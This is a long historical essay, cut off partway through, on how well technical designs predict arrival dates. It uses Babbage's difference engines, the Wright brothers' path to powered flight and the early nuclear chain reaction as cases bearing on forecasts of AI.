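# Why detailed technical designs fail to predict when a capability arrives

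## What a design settles and what it leaves open: Babbage's engines

Charles Babbage (1791–1871) was an English mathematician who designed automatic calculating machines in great detail but never finished one at full size. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating half of one of them from drawings he made in the late 1840s, and it worked. His engines are a well-documented example of a general problem in forecasting technology. Engineers can often show from known science that a machine is possible and still have little idea whether it will exist in five years or in a hundred and fifty. People who try to forecast when artificial intelligence will match human experts face a version of the same problem, and they often argue from earlier technologies such as flight, the atomic bomb or fusion power. Babbage's case is a good place to begin because his design was eventually built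 and tested.

### The machines and the drawings

Babbage wanted to rid printed mathematical tables of errors. Navigators, insurers and engineers depended on these tables. Human "computers" calculated the numbers, clerks copied them and printers set them in loose type, and people made mistakes at each stage. Doron Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993) cites a writer of 1834 who found 3,700 acknowledged errors in a sample of 40 volumes.

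The Difference Engine was designed only to tabulate polynomials by repeated addition and print the results. It uses the method of finite differences, which can be illustrated with cubes. The gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37, the gaps between those are 12 and 18, and the gap between those is 6. This third difference is always 6 for cubes, so addition gives the next cube: 6 plus 18 is 24, 24 plus 37 is 61, and 61 plus 64 is 125. Any polynomial of degree *n* has a constant *n*th difference. Since polynomials can approximate logarithms and many other functions, a machine that only adds can produce many useful tables. In Babbage's engines, a toothed wheel represents each digit by its angle, and a column of wheels holds a number.

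The Analytical Engine, which Babbage conceived by 1834, was far more ambitious. Swade's biographical dictionary entry *Babbage, Charles* (2004) describes a general-purpose machine, controlled by punched cards, that could add, subtract, multiply and divide in any order. It could also repeat a sequence of operations and take a different next step depending on a result. Babbage separated the part that stored numbers from the part that worked on them, as the designers of electronic computers did a century later. He kept revising the plans until he died.

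Babbage learned how to simplify his first Difference Engine while working on multiplication and control for the Analytical Engine. Between 1847 and 1849 he drew Difference Engine No. 2, with eight columns of 31 wheels, enough to tabulate a seventh-degree polynomial to 31 figures. It needed about a third as many parts as the first engine. Twenty large drawings and some tracings show its mechanisms. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, they are not manufacturing drawings, because Babbage did not specify tolerances, materials, finish or methods of manufacture.

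### How the money stopped

Public money paid for the first engine. In June 1823 the chancellor of the exchequer granted Babbage £1,500 in a private interview that nobody seems to have recorded. Babbage engaged Joseph Clement, a London engineer, to make the parts. By the end of 1832 Clement had assembled about a seventh of the machine as a demonstration piece, which still runs perfectly. In March 1833 he stopped work in a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop to new buildings beside Babbage's house. By then he had made about 12,000 parts, nearly everything the calculating section needed, but not the other 12,000 or so needed for printing.

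Slow payment lay behind the dispute. Roberts, in *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, found that Clement supplied most of the working capital himself. Clement billed every six months. Unpaid arbitrators, busy engineers with their own firms, checked each bill, and then Treasury auditors checked it again, which could delay payment by another month or more. In January 1834 Clement asked to resume work, on condition of quarterly accounts and paid arbitrators, but he never did. Roberts puts the government's spending at £15,288 on engineering and £2,190 on buildings. For comparison, a steam locomotive of 1831 cost £784.

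For the next eight years successive governments neither finished the engine nor dropped it. In 1842 Sir Robert Peel's government, which was trying to save public money, consulted two astronomers. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called the engine useless. John Herschel, an old friend of Babbage, was noncommittal and said that if finishing it would cost another £16,000, ministers should weigh that against the benefit. The government withdrew from the project. On 11 November Babbage went to see Peel with a proposal to relieve the Treasury of part of the burden, but the two men argued and Babbage walked out before presenting it. In 1852 he offered the government the plans for No. 2, without success.

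### The Science Museum builds No. 2

In 1985 Allan Bromley of the University of Sydney, who had been studying the drawings for some years, brought the museum a two-page proposal to build No. 2 by 1991, the bicentenary of Babbage's birth. The design was very nearly correct, and none of its faults affected the logic of the machine. Babbage had left out locks for the figure wheels, so setting up a calculation spoiled the numbers already entered. One major assembly appeared to serve no purpose. The worst fault was in the carry mechanism, which advances the next wheel when a digit passes nine. Some wheels turned the wrong way, and the mechanism could not have worked as drawn. Bromley mirror-reversed the faulty parts. The team devised the missing locks, used only devices that Babbage could have used, and made each addition removable.

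A specialist firm then spent about six months expanding Babbage's drawings into fifty new ones, which fixed the dimensions, material and tolerance of all 4,000 parts of the calculating section. To decide how precise the parts should be, Bromley and a colleague measured pieces that Clement had made for the first engine and found that Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2.0 thousandths of an inch. The museum chose a modern standard that it was confident Victorian craftsmen could have met, but it did not restrict itself to their methods. Computer-controlled machines cut the many repeated parts, and the builders welded pieces that Babbage would have forged.

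In June 1990 the contractor went bankrupt, just as the museum was about to sign. The museum hired the firm's two engineers the next day and posted the orders to subcontractors that evening. The engine went on public show a year later but kept jamming, and the engineers had to invent ways of tracing each jam. Even the machine-cut parts were not interchangeable, and the carry mechanism in particular needed adjusting to within a few thousandths of an inch. On 29 November 1991 the engine produced the first 100 values of a table of seventh powers, all correct. Swade reported fourteen months later that it had made no errors since. The engine cost just under £300,000. The printer, which needed another 4,000 parts, had to wait for a sponsor, and the museum finished it in 2002.

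### Why Babbage failed

Clement's measured parts, the section that has run since 1832, and the 1991 engine are all evidence against the usual explanation, that Victorian workshops could not cut metal accurately enough. Swade also found no contemporary evidence for it. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and co-authors, repeats the explanation and compares Babbage to Leonardo da Vinci, as an inventor whose parts were beyond the tools of his time. The museum's work shows that Victorian precision was good enough, but because modern machines did the repetitive cutting, it cannot show what thousands of such parts would have cost in 1850.

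Cost is a better explanation, though the state could afford the sum. The engineering money came out of a contingency fund of roughly £130,000 a year, and by Roberts's figures the engine took about one per cent of it annually. But nobody could say what the total would be. Swade (1999), in *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, a talk at Stanford University, says the arrangement had no budget, ceiling, staged payments or delivery date. After a decade, ministers had one-seventh of a machine and faced possibly having to spend as much again.

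Babbage made enemies easily, which cannot have helped. He published a savage attack on the Royal Society in 1830, and he believed that Airy's hostility to the engines was personal. But the Royal Society still reported favourably on the engine in 1831, and the Treasury went on paying. Only the dispute with Clement demonstrably stopped work, and a better system of payment might have prevented that dispute.

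The fourth possibility is that few people needed the machine, and another engine provides something close to a second trial. Georg Scheutz, a Stockholm printer and publisher, read about Babbage's engine in 1834 and set out to build one with his teenage son Edvard. Their wooden-framed prototype was working by 1843, though Edvard had only hand tools and a primitive lathe. The Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz* describes what happened to the two metal versions that followed. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought the first, finished in 1853, for £1,000. The British government, which had refused Babbage, paid for the second. The firm of Bryan Donkin, one of the engineers who had checked Clement's bills, made it in 1859.

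Neither machine did much useful work. Dudley Observatory's *No Longer in the Collection* (2023) calls the Albany engine too unreliable for constant use. Two of the observatory's astronomers could keep it going, but two others could not. The London engine contributed a little to a life table of 1864 but never produced the savings its buyers hoped for, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt.

So a workable difference engine could be built in the 1850s for far less than the Treasury had spent, but hardly anybody wanted one. A more reliable machine might have found more users, though. The Scheutz machines were temperamental because they lacked the safeguards that made Babbage's engines jam rather than give a wrong answer. The Computer History Museum attributes Babbage's failure as much to politics, economics and personalities as to technology, and the Scheutzes' experience is a reason to think economics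 mattered most.

No one has yet built the Analytical Engine. Swade (2025), in *Analytical Engine Project Report*, says that a colleague spent some ten years on a technical analysis of the drawings, and that the project still had to decide which version to build from four decades of revisions. A computer simulation of the division procedure works after a few small fixes. General-purpose computers arrived in the 1940s using different components, first electrical relays and then vacuum tubes. Howard Aiken, who developed the electromechanical Harvard Mark I, knew of Babbage's work through a fragment of the first engine at Harvard, but Swade judges Babbage's direct influence on the electronic computer to be tenuous. The relay dates from the 1830s, so it already existed while Babbage was designing the Analytical Engine with gear wheels, and anyone who tried in 1840 to forecast computers from his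 plans would have been studying the wrong components.

### Feasibility, arrival and commitment

Babbage's engines help clarify several terms that forecasters use loosely. A *design* is a description of a machine or method detailed enough to check against known science or to build from. *Feasibility* is whether anyone can build the thing at all, not when someone will. The engine built in 1991 showed that Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 was feasible, some 140 years after he drew it.

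*Arrival* can mean the first demonstration, the first practical version, or wide deployment. Difference engines were first demonstrated in 1822, with a small model of Babbage's, or in 1832, with the section Clement built. The first practical version was arguably the Scheutzes' in the 1850s, and difference engines were never widely deployed. Whether someone was right to predict in 1823 that they would "arrive" within forty years depends on which event the person meant.

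A *dated forecast* names a year or a span of years, so anyone can check whether it was right. The Treasury never fixed a completion date with Babbage, but Bromley's 1985 proposal included one. The calculating section was finished four weeks before that date, and the printer eleven years after it.

A *key variable* is the measurable quantity that must pass some level, the *threshold*, before a capability works. For Babbage's engines, the obvious candidate is the repeatability of machined parts, with a threshold of a few thousandths of an inch. Clement had passed it by the early 1830s, before Babbage designed No. 2. An *open sub-problem* is a part of the task that nobody has yet shown how to do. No. 2 contained mistakes that a competent engineer could find and correct, but no sizeable open sub-problem. The Analytical Engine is harder to judge, because its drawings vary in completeness and the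 simulation showed that its control mechanism needs to be more complex than modern scholars had thought.

*Commitment* means money, people and authority assigned to finishing a project, as distinct from interest in it. Babbage was a celebrity and learned men praised his engine, but after 1833 almost no one except Babbage himself was committed to it. The museum had a curator who made the engine a personal crusade, pledges from five computer companies, its own guarantee to cover the costs, and a fixed anniversary to meet. It turned drawings that had lain unused for more than 130 years into a working machine in six. In this case commitment explains the delay much better than any key variable does, though one case does not establish a rule.

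### Exploratory engineering

Drexler later called work of this sort *exploratory engineering*, which means working out from known physics what future machines could do before the tools to build them exist. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) includes among its examples Alan Turing's analysis of mechanical computation in the 1930s and researchers' algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. Drexler's favourite example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century nobody could make a large rocket, but engineers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure, so they had good reason to think orbit was attainable.

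Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, compares the method to theoretical computer science, which studies what is easy, hard or impossible and leaves building to others. He accepts only designs that rely on mature physics and have conservative margins. This excludes wormholes and also long-range weather forecasting, because better forecasts would need new science.

Szabo says explicitly that the aim is to show what can happen, not to predict that it will. Drexler and his co-authors agree, in the same chapter where they get Babbage wrong: "Technology timetables can't be calculated from the laws of nature". In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Drexler forgets this in practice and writes as if the technology will come suddenly and perhaps soon. Hanson accepts the physics but points out that it is also consistent with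 the technology taking a few centuries, or millennia, to arrive.

The most recent defence of exploratory engineering is *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It starts from the claim that once AI automates its own research, technologies such as molecular nanotechnology will follow within a few years. Epoch AI thinks people have studied how capable such AI might be but neglected how hard the particular technologies are. It answers the objection that exploratory engineering never works with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years early. On this account, the method has to show a plausible engineering pathway given enough resources, but not when anyone will take it.

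Epoch AI also wants researchers to pick a technology, assume a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities and speeds, and estimate how long those workers would need. This estimate is conditional because it assumes the commitment of resources and covers only the engineering. Babbage's engine suggests that such estimates can be reasonable when a design has no open sub-problems. Bromley had six years in mind, and the calculating section took six. The engine also suggests that these estimates go wrong when the resources don't arrive. The printer was about as large a job as the calculating section, with drawings by the same person, but it took eleven years longer for lack of money. A forecaster who wants a calendar date still has to predict the commitment of resources, and physics doesn't help with that prediction.

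### The choice of cases

Babbage's engines are one of several cases, spread over more than two centuries, in which designs or forecasts can be compared with what followed. Most of the cases are stalls. Fusion power, Drexler's molecular manufacturing and the crewed expedition to Mars all had serious designs or confident dates decades ago, and driverless cars fell years behind the dates their developers gave. Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction arrived soon after eminent people had dismissed them, and the Moon landing met its date. The milestones of AI research include both long delays and surprises. A set of only stalls could not show which signals distinguish a stall from an arrival, because every signal in it would seem to precede failure.

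These cases are not a random sample. Writers remember the expert who declared flight impossible and the physicist who promised fusion in twenty years because both make good stories. They have less reason to remember a forecast that came out roughly right. Designs that rested on a mistake and disappeared are missing altogether, because no museum spends £300,000 on building them. Epoch AI concedes the same weakness in its own examples, which it selected to make its point, and says the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. The proportion of stalls among such cases therefore can't show how often new technologies stall. Even in Babbage's story, the famous machine is the one that nobody finished. The Scheutz engine, which worked but not very well and was bought by two customers, may have had a more ordinary career for an invention.

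## Powered flight, 1799 to 1908

Like Babbage's engines, the aeroplane was designed long before anyone built one that worked. In 1799 George Cayley, an English baronet, engraved on a silver disc a design for a flying machine with fixed wings for lift, paddles for thrust and a tail to steady and steer it. Most earlier designs copied birds, whose wings supply both lift and thrust. Cayley used separate parts for each, as nearly all aeroplane designers have done since. He published his theory in 1809 and 1810, and predicted that families would travel by air with their belongings at 20 to 100 miles an hour.

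The first controlled, powered flight with a person aboard took place on 17 December 1903, 104 years after Cayley's disc. The delay was partly because Cayley's design was much less complete than Babbage's. It settled the general arrangement, but nobody could build a light enough engine, and nobody knew how to keep such a machine balanced in moving air. Cayley worked on the engine himself, and even tried one that burned gunpowder.

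### Machines with enough power

Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, drew a helicopter in the early 1870s, but every engine he considered was too heavy. Twenty years later he built his own engines. In *Artificial and Natural Flight*, Maxim (1908) describes a steam-driven machine that weighed just under 8,000 pounds with three men aboard and whose engines delivered 363 horsepower to two large propellers. It ran on steel rails, beneath wooden rails meant to keep it from rising more than an inch or so. On one run in 1894, it lifted off the steel rails after about 600 feet and pressed against the wooden ones so hard that an axle buckled. The rear end broke free, a wheel tore up about 100 feet of the upper track, and Maxim shut off the steam. He estimated the total lift at 10,000 pounds or more.

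Maxim meant to steer by running one propeller faster than the other, and he set the outer wings at an upward angle so that the machine would level itself. He never tried either method in free flight. According to the Wright brothers, he gave up after spending $100,000.

Two other builders had government money. Clément Ader, a French engineer, made a steam-powered hop of about 50 metres in 1890, a few inches off the ground and without real control. The French army paid for a successor, which failed its trials in 1897. Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam model more than half a mile in 1896. It weighed roughly 30 pounds. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly developed a petrol engine for it that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed some 200 pounds, and nobody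 else had one nearly as good. The full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. The War Department's final report said that a useful machine would still take "years of constant work and study by experts".

### Four opinions from 1901

In 1901 there were several well-informed opinions about when people would fly. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had written a history of flying machines and built his own gliders, gave one on 18 September, when he introduced Wilbur Wright to the Western Society of Engineers. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the society's printed record of the evening, begins with his introduction. He said that engineers who studied flight had always concluded that the great obstacle was the weight of the motor. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine, the marine type, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower,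 and a locomotive 200. Builders had since made steam engines weighing 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines weighing 12½ to 15. Chanute thought this gave "some hope" of flight for limited purposes, once somebody had solved the problem of stability.

Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, with his brother Orville, agreed. He divided the problem into three parts: wings to hold the machine up, an engine and propellers to drive it, and a way to balance and steer it in the air. He considered the first two largely solved and cited Maxim's machine as evidence. Once someone solves the third, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

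In the same month, the popular magazine *McClure's* published a much gloomier article by Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers. Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its dimensions and its wing surface only with the square, so the smallest possible flyer would succeed first. It would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". A machine able to carry a man needed "some new metal or some new force". Birds seemed to support his argument, since the largest flying bird he mentioned, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to take off after a full meal.

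Newcomb also rejected the common argument that the nineteenth century had produced so many wonders that nothing was impossible. Most of those wonders, such as the telegraph and the telephone, were things nobody had been trying to invent a hundred years before. Flight was an old, much-studied goal, and he compared it to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before they proved it impossible. In modern terms, he chose a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. His choice was reasonable, but others were available. The novelist H. G. Wells looked at the recent work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim and Chanute and wrote in the same year that an aeroplane would very probably fly and land safely before 1950.

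The fourth opinion was Wilbur Wright's, given privately. In November 1908 he told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. (Orville later gave the figure as a thousand years.) Wilbur said the error had shocked him so much that he had avoided making predictions ever since. He was recalling the remark seven years later, but it fits the brothers' mood after a disappointing summer of experiments. Wilbur flew 27 months after the remark, yet he had given a later date than Wells, who knew far less about flight.

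### Newcomb's arithmetic

Newcomb's law is correct, and simple algebra shows its effect on the speed needed to fly. A wing's lift is proportional to its area times the square of its speed. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so the speed a machine needs is proportional to the square root of its weight per unit of wing area. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight and the wing area by four, so the load on each square foot doubles and the machine must fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast.

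The power a machine needs is its air resistance times its speed. If the larger machine is equally efficient, its resistance is the same fraction of its weight as before, so the power needed *per pound* rises by the same factor as the speed, 1.41. Since the weight rises 8 times, the total power rises 8 × 1.41, or about 11 times. The Wrights had run into this problem as boys, when they made bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and were astonished that the bigger ones flew worse.

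But by Chanute's figures, the best steam engines had improved sixfold in power per pound in fifteen years. If larger engines kept the same power per pound, that gain would allow a machine 36 times as long, because the power needed per pound grows with the square root of length. Newcomb expected larger engines to do worse, with an engine of doubled dimensions, and so eight times the weight, producing more than four times the power but less than eight. If it produced only four times the power, each doubling of the whole machine's dimensions would halve the power available per pound and raise the power needed per pound 1.41 times, a total penalty of 2.83 times. Even then, the sixfold gain would allow a machine 3.3 times as long and 36 times as heavy. A builder can also avoid much of the engine penalty by adding cylinders instead of making one cylinder bigger.

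A more basic weakness is that the law gives the rate at which the difficulty grows with size, but not the size at which flight becomes impossible. Finding that size requires measuring how much power a machine of a given size needs, and Newcomb offered no such measurement. Wright had one from his 1901 glider, which weighed 240 pounds with him on it. From its angle of descent, he calculated that it needed less than three horsepower to stay up at 24 miles an hour. Allowing for the weight of a motor, he estimated that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds, or about 17 pounds per horsepower, would probably do. On this key variable, engine weight per horsepower, the marine engine of 1886 was more than three times too heavy, but the petrol engines of 1901 were already light enough when Newcomb's article came out. Langley's 30-pound model had also flown five years before the article, which is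 hard to reconcile with a limit of one insect.

Newcomb's demand for a new metal rested on a similar oversight. He imagined the wing as a solid sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board, and weighing no more than a ton. No such sheet existed, but Chanute had built a glider in 1896 with two light wings, one above the other, held apart by struts and diagonal wires like the sides of a truss bridge. The stiffness came from the depth of the frame, so the wings could be cloth stretched over wood.

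Wright also explained why flight had arrived so late compared with steamships. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still move at 4 miles an hour with one, so inventors could start with feeble boats and improve them. An aeroplane that flies at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower might need 500 to stay in the air, and with anything less it does not fly at all. Because of this threshold, decades of progress in engines produced little visible progress in flying.

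### Learning to balance

The brothers became seriously interested in flight after the death of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made some two thousand glides from hilltops before a fall killed him in 1896. Lilienthal kept his balance by swinging his body. They estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, mostly in glides lasting a few seconds. They thought the problem remained unsolved because nobody had practiced enough.

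They also thought that his method could never work on a larger machine. Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that a pilot can shift only his own weight, and only a little way, while the force of a gust increases with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind. They decided to use the wind itself to restore balance, with wings that could twist so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, gained lift and rose. This *wing warping* produced a correcting force that grew at the same rate as the disturbance. A small adjustable surface in front controlled the up-and-down motion. Other designers wanted a machine that righted itself, but the Wrights deliberately built one that relied on the pilot for balance.

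In 1900 the Wright brothers took a glider to Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, because of its steady winds. They hoped to tether it like a kite and practise for hours, but it lifted too little, and they got about two minutes of gliding. The 1901 glider was nearly twice as large but produced only about a third of the lift that the standard tables predicted. Warping the wings also unexpectedly turned the machine the wrong way in free flight, because the wing with the steeper angle met more resistance, slowed down and sank instead of rising. The brothers wrote later that everyone in the field was "simply groping in the dark".

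In a lecture that September, Wilbur listed wings among the problems that were largely solved, even though he also reported the missing lift. He was right that balance was the most important open sub-problem, but he underestimated the trouble with wings. He also counted propellers as solved. When the brothers asked how marine engineers designed ships' propellers, they learned that the engineers had only rules of thumb, so the brothers spent months working out a theory themselves.

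To design their wings, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel between October and December 1901 and tested nearly 50 small wing shapes in it, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½ degrees. One result contradicted all earlier work: the pressure on a flat square surface was greater at 30 degrees than at 45. To check it, they fixed two flat plates to a weathervane at 80 degrees to each other. If their figures were right, the vane would not point straight into the wind, and it didn't.

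The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from their own tables, and it performed as they had calculated. They corrected the reversed turns with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing warping. According to *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, a Library of Congress timeline of their lives, they made between 700 and 1,000 glides in five weeks that autumn, the longest of them 622½ feet. That gave them more practice than any earlier glider pilot had had in so short a time.

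### The engine and the first flights

The Wrights did not turn to the engine until then. They wrote to a number of manufacturers asking for a motor that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy, and the one that offered a motor seemed to have exaggerated its power. So the brothers designed their own, and Charles Taylor, the mechanic in their bicycle shop, machined the parts. The engine was running on the test block six weeks after they began designing it. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and settled at 12, which they later decided was less than half of what an engine of that size should produce.

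The Wrights' engine produced twelve horsepower and weighed a little under 200 pounds, or about 16 pounds per horsepower. That was close to Wilbur's 1901 estimate of what flight required, and no better than the petrol engines Chanute had described that year. Manly's engine for Langley produced about four times as much power per pound. The Wrights could manage with an ordinary engine because their machine needed less power for its weight. It weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, or over 60 pounds per horsepower, while Maxim's had lifted fewer than 30 pounds per horsepower. This was partly because Maxim's machine ran faster and partly because the Wrights had better wings and propellers. At Maxim's ratio, the Wrights' engine would have lifted about 330 pounds, roughly the combined weight of the engine and one man.

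Broken propeller shafts delayed the Wright brothers by weeks in the autumn of 1903. On 14 December Wilbur took off from a slope, climbed too steeply and came down after 3½ seconds. On 17 December, on level ground and into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour, they made four flights in front of five local people. The first, by Orville, lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the last, by Wilbur, lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. A gust then rolled the machine over and wrecked it.

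*They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the public's scepticism, estimates that the Wright brothers' whole effort would have cost less than $2,000 even if they had charged for their own labour. The brothers, who had a bicycle shop, succeeded where the three best-funded builders failed. This differs from Babbage's case, where commitment in the form of money and authority seemed to explain the delay.

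The flights of December 1903 were a first demonstration, in the sense used for Babbage's engines, and the machine still could not turn reliably. In 1904 the brothers moved to a pasture near Dayton, where Wilbur flew the first full circle that September, but in tight turns the machine sometimes rolled over whatever the pilot did. They did not fully solve this until the end of September 1905. On 5 October Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes, a fair date for the first practical version. Wide deployment took several more years. The first commercial sale of an aeroplane in the United States was in June 1909.

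### Why hardly anyone believed it

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that mathematicians and engineers might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". It based this on the time evolution had needed to give birds wings. The Wrights began assembling their machine the same day. They flew it at Kitty Hawk 69 days after the editorial, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*. The editorial was mostly a joke at Langley's expense, but on 10 December the paper seriously urged him to stop wasting his time and money on flying.

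Newcomb returned to the subject in an article on 22 October, asking how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second could stop without smashing the machine (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). He doubted that any inventor had a workable answer even on paper. The Wrights had published their answer in December 1901, in the text of Wilbur's lecture. Their gliders landed at over 20 miles an hour, with the pilot lying flat on the lower wing, and neither pilot nor machine was harmed. Eight weeks after Newcomb's article, their powered machine flew at about 45 feet per second through the air, but only about 10 feet per second over the ground because of a strong headwind.

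The most famous sentence attributed to Newcomb, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "utterly impossible", may not be his. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* has found no source for it. He was more careful in the 1903 article, where he said that past experience did not make his conclusion certain, and that people in the twentieth century might well discover natural forces that would carry them between continents. By 1906, a year after Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles, Newcomb had become more confident. In a book that year he called the proof against long-distance flight with known materials and forces about as complete as such a proof could be.

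Few people heard about the Wright brothers' flights, although the brothers had invited the press. In the spring of 1904 about a dozen reporters came to the pasture, but the wind was weak, the engine misfired and the machine ran off the end of its track without rising. Several came back the next day and saw a 60-foot glide. After that the newspapers took little interest, partly because they did not distinguish aeroplanes from airships, which already made longer trips. In October 1905 the Wrights stopped flying for two and a half years. They had no patent until May 1906 and wanted a buyer before competitors could study the machine. The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification had turned them down in January 1905. It turned them down again on 27 October, saying it would take no action until somebody showed it a machine that could fly level and carry a man. In February 1906 the Paris edition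 of the *New York Herald* called the brothers "either fliers or liars".

Sceptics in 1906 also had good reason to demand a public demonstration. Wilbur said in a 1909 deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, that flight was by common consent the "standard of impossibility". Many inventors had made false claims, Maxim and Langley had failed publicly at great expense, and the evidence for the Wrights' claims was a few photographs and the word of some neighbours.

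Wilbur Wright gave a public flying demonstration near Le Mans, France, on 8 August 1908. Members of the Aéro-Club de France and Paris reporters were in the crowd. In *Wilbur Wright*, someone who visited that month recalls travelling there to see something "hitherto doubted". Orville flew for the US Army in September, until a propeller blade broke on the 17th and the crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. By the end of the year Wilbur had made a flight of more than two hours and twenty minutes.

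### Engine weight as a predictor

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that someone could have predicted the arrival of powered flight from engines alone, as part of a case about forecasting AI. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, plotted the power-to-weight ratios of engines by date, with a line for bird muscle. The engines improved steadily and reached the line at about the time people first flew. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, even a crude design would fly, so a steady rise in power would eventually have produced aeroplanes without the Wrights.

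Kokotajlo acknowledges that the data are thin. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight figures for many of the engines. Many of the steam points use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engines' power-to-weight ratio. The bird line comes from a single species. Kokotajlo expects none of this to change the overall picture.

The predicted date depends a good deal on where the line is drawn, though. Maxim made a similar comparison in 1908, reporting an estimate that a 12-pound goose exerts about a twelfth of a horsepower in flight, or 144 pounds of goose per horsepower. The marine engines of 1886 already produced more than twice as much power per pound. Counting only the flight muscles, roughly a fifth of the bird's weight, gives about 29 pounds per horsepower, which engines passed between 1886 and 1901. A forecaster in 1886 could have chosen either number. Kokotajlo guessed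 that power-to-weight was the key variable before looking up the data, but already knew when people first flew.

Critics reply that flight needed both an engine and a theory, and that Ader, Maxim and Langley had engines and failed. This is a strong objection to the idea that power was sufficient, since Langley's engine was far better than the Wrights'. It is less clear what the failures show about control. Langley's machine crashed on launch both times, before its pilot could steer, and Maxim's ran between rails, though the rails do show that Maxim did not trust himself to control it.

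Both sides can be right if the question is which decade flight would arrive in. Engines were good enough by the mid-1890s at the latest, and controlled flight followed in 1903. The lag was short because two people could work on the remaining sub-problem cheaply, with gliders, before they had an engine, but it could have been longer. In Europe, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in 1906, and Henri Farman flew a full circle in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur Wright did. The Wrights may have influenced even those dates. Dayton History Books, a local-history collection, says that belief in flying machines was at its "lowest ebb" in France until Chanute described the brothers' gliders there in 1903. If he hadn't given that talk, the French might have started later, so their flights don't show how soon someone else would have succeeded without the Wrights.

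## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

Nuclear energy arrived much faster than flight. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to atoms for power was talking "moonshine". A little over nine years later the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Expectations are also better recorded than they were for flight, because physicists and officials repeatedly estimated how likely success was and how long it would take, and many of those estimates survive alongside the measurements behind them.

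### What Rutherford ruled out

Reports of the speech differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints two of them. *The Times* reported that Rutherford called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and *Nature* described hopes of power from it as "the merest moonshine". Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, which used a beam of protons from a new accelerator to set off nuclear reactions. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, and the machine had to supply energy to every one.

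Whether Rutherford was wrong about anything else depends on his wording. According to *Invention & Technology*'s "The Atom Bomb Part 1", a history of the first reactor, he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to what physicists then knew. With that qualifier, he was describing what was possible in 1933, not predicting what would be possible by 1943. But a footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that people cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". That forecast was wrong within a generation. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford saw a terrible weapon coming and played down atomic energy on purpose. If so, his public remarks are poor evidence of what he expected, but a theory about private motives is hard to test.

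### An idea without an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after the Reichstag fire, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at each step and reach 1,024 after ten. A large enough lump of the element would keep the reaction going without anyone having to accelerate particles.

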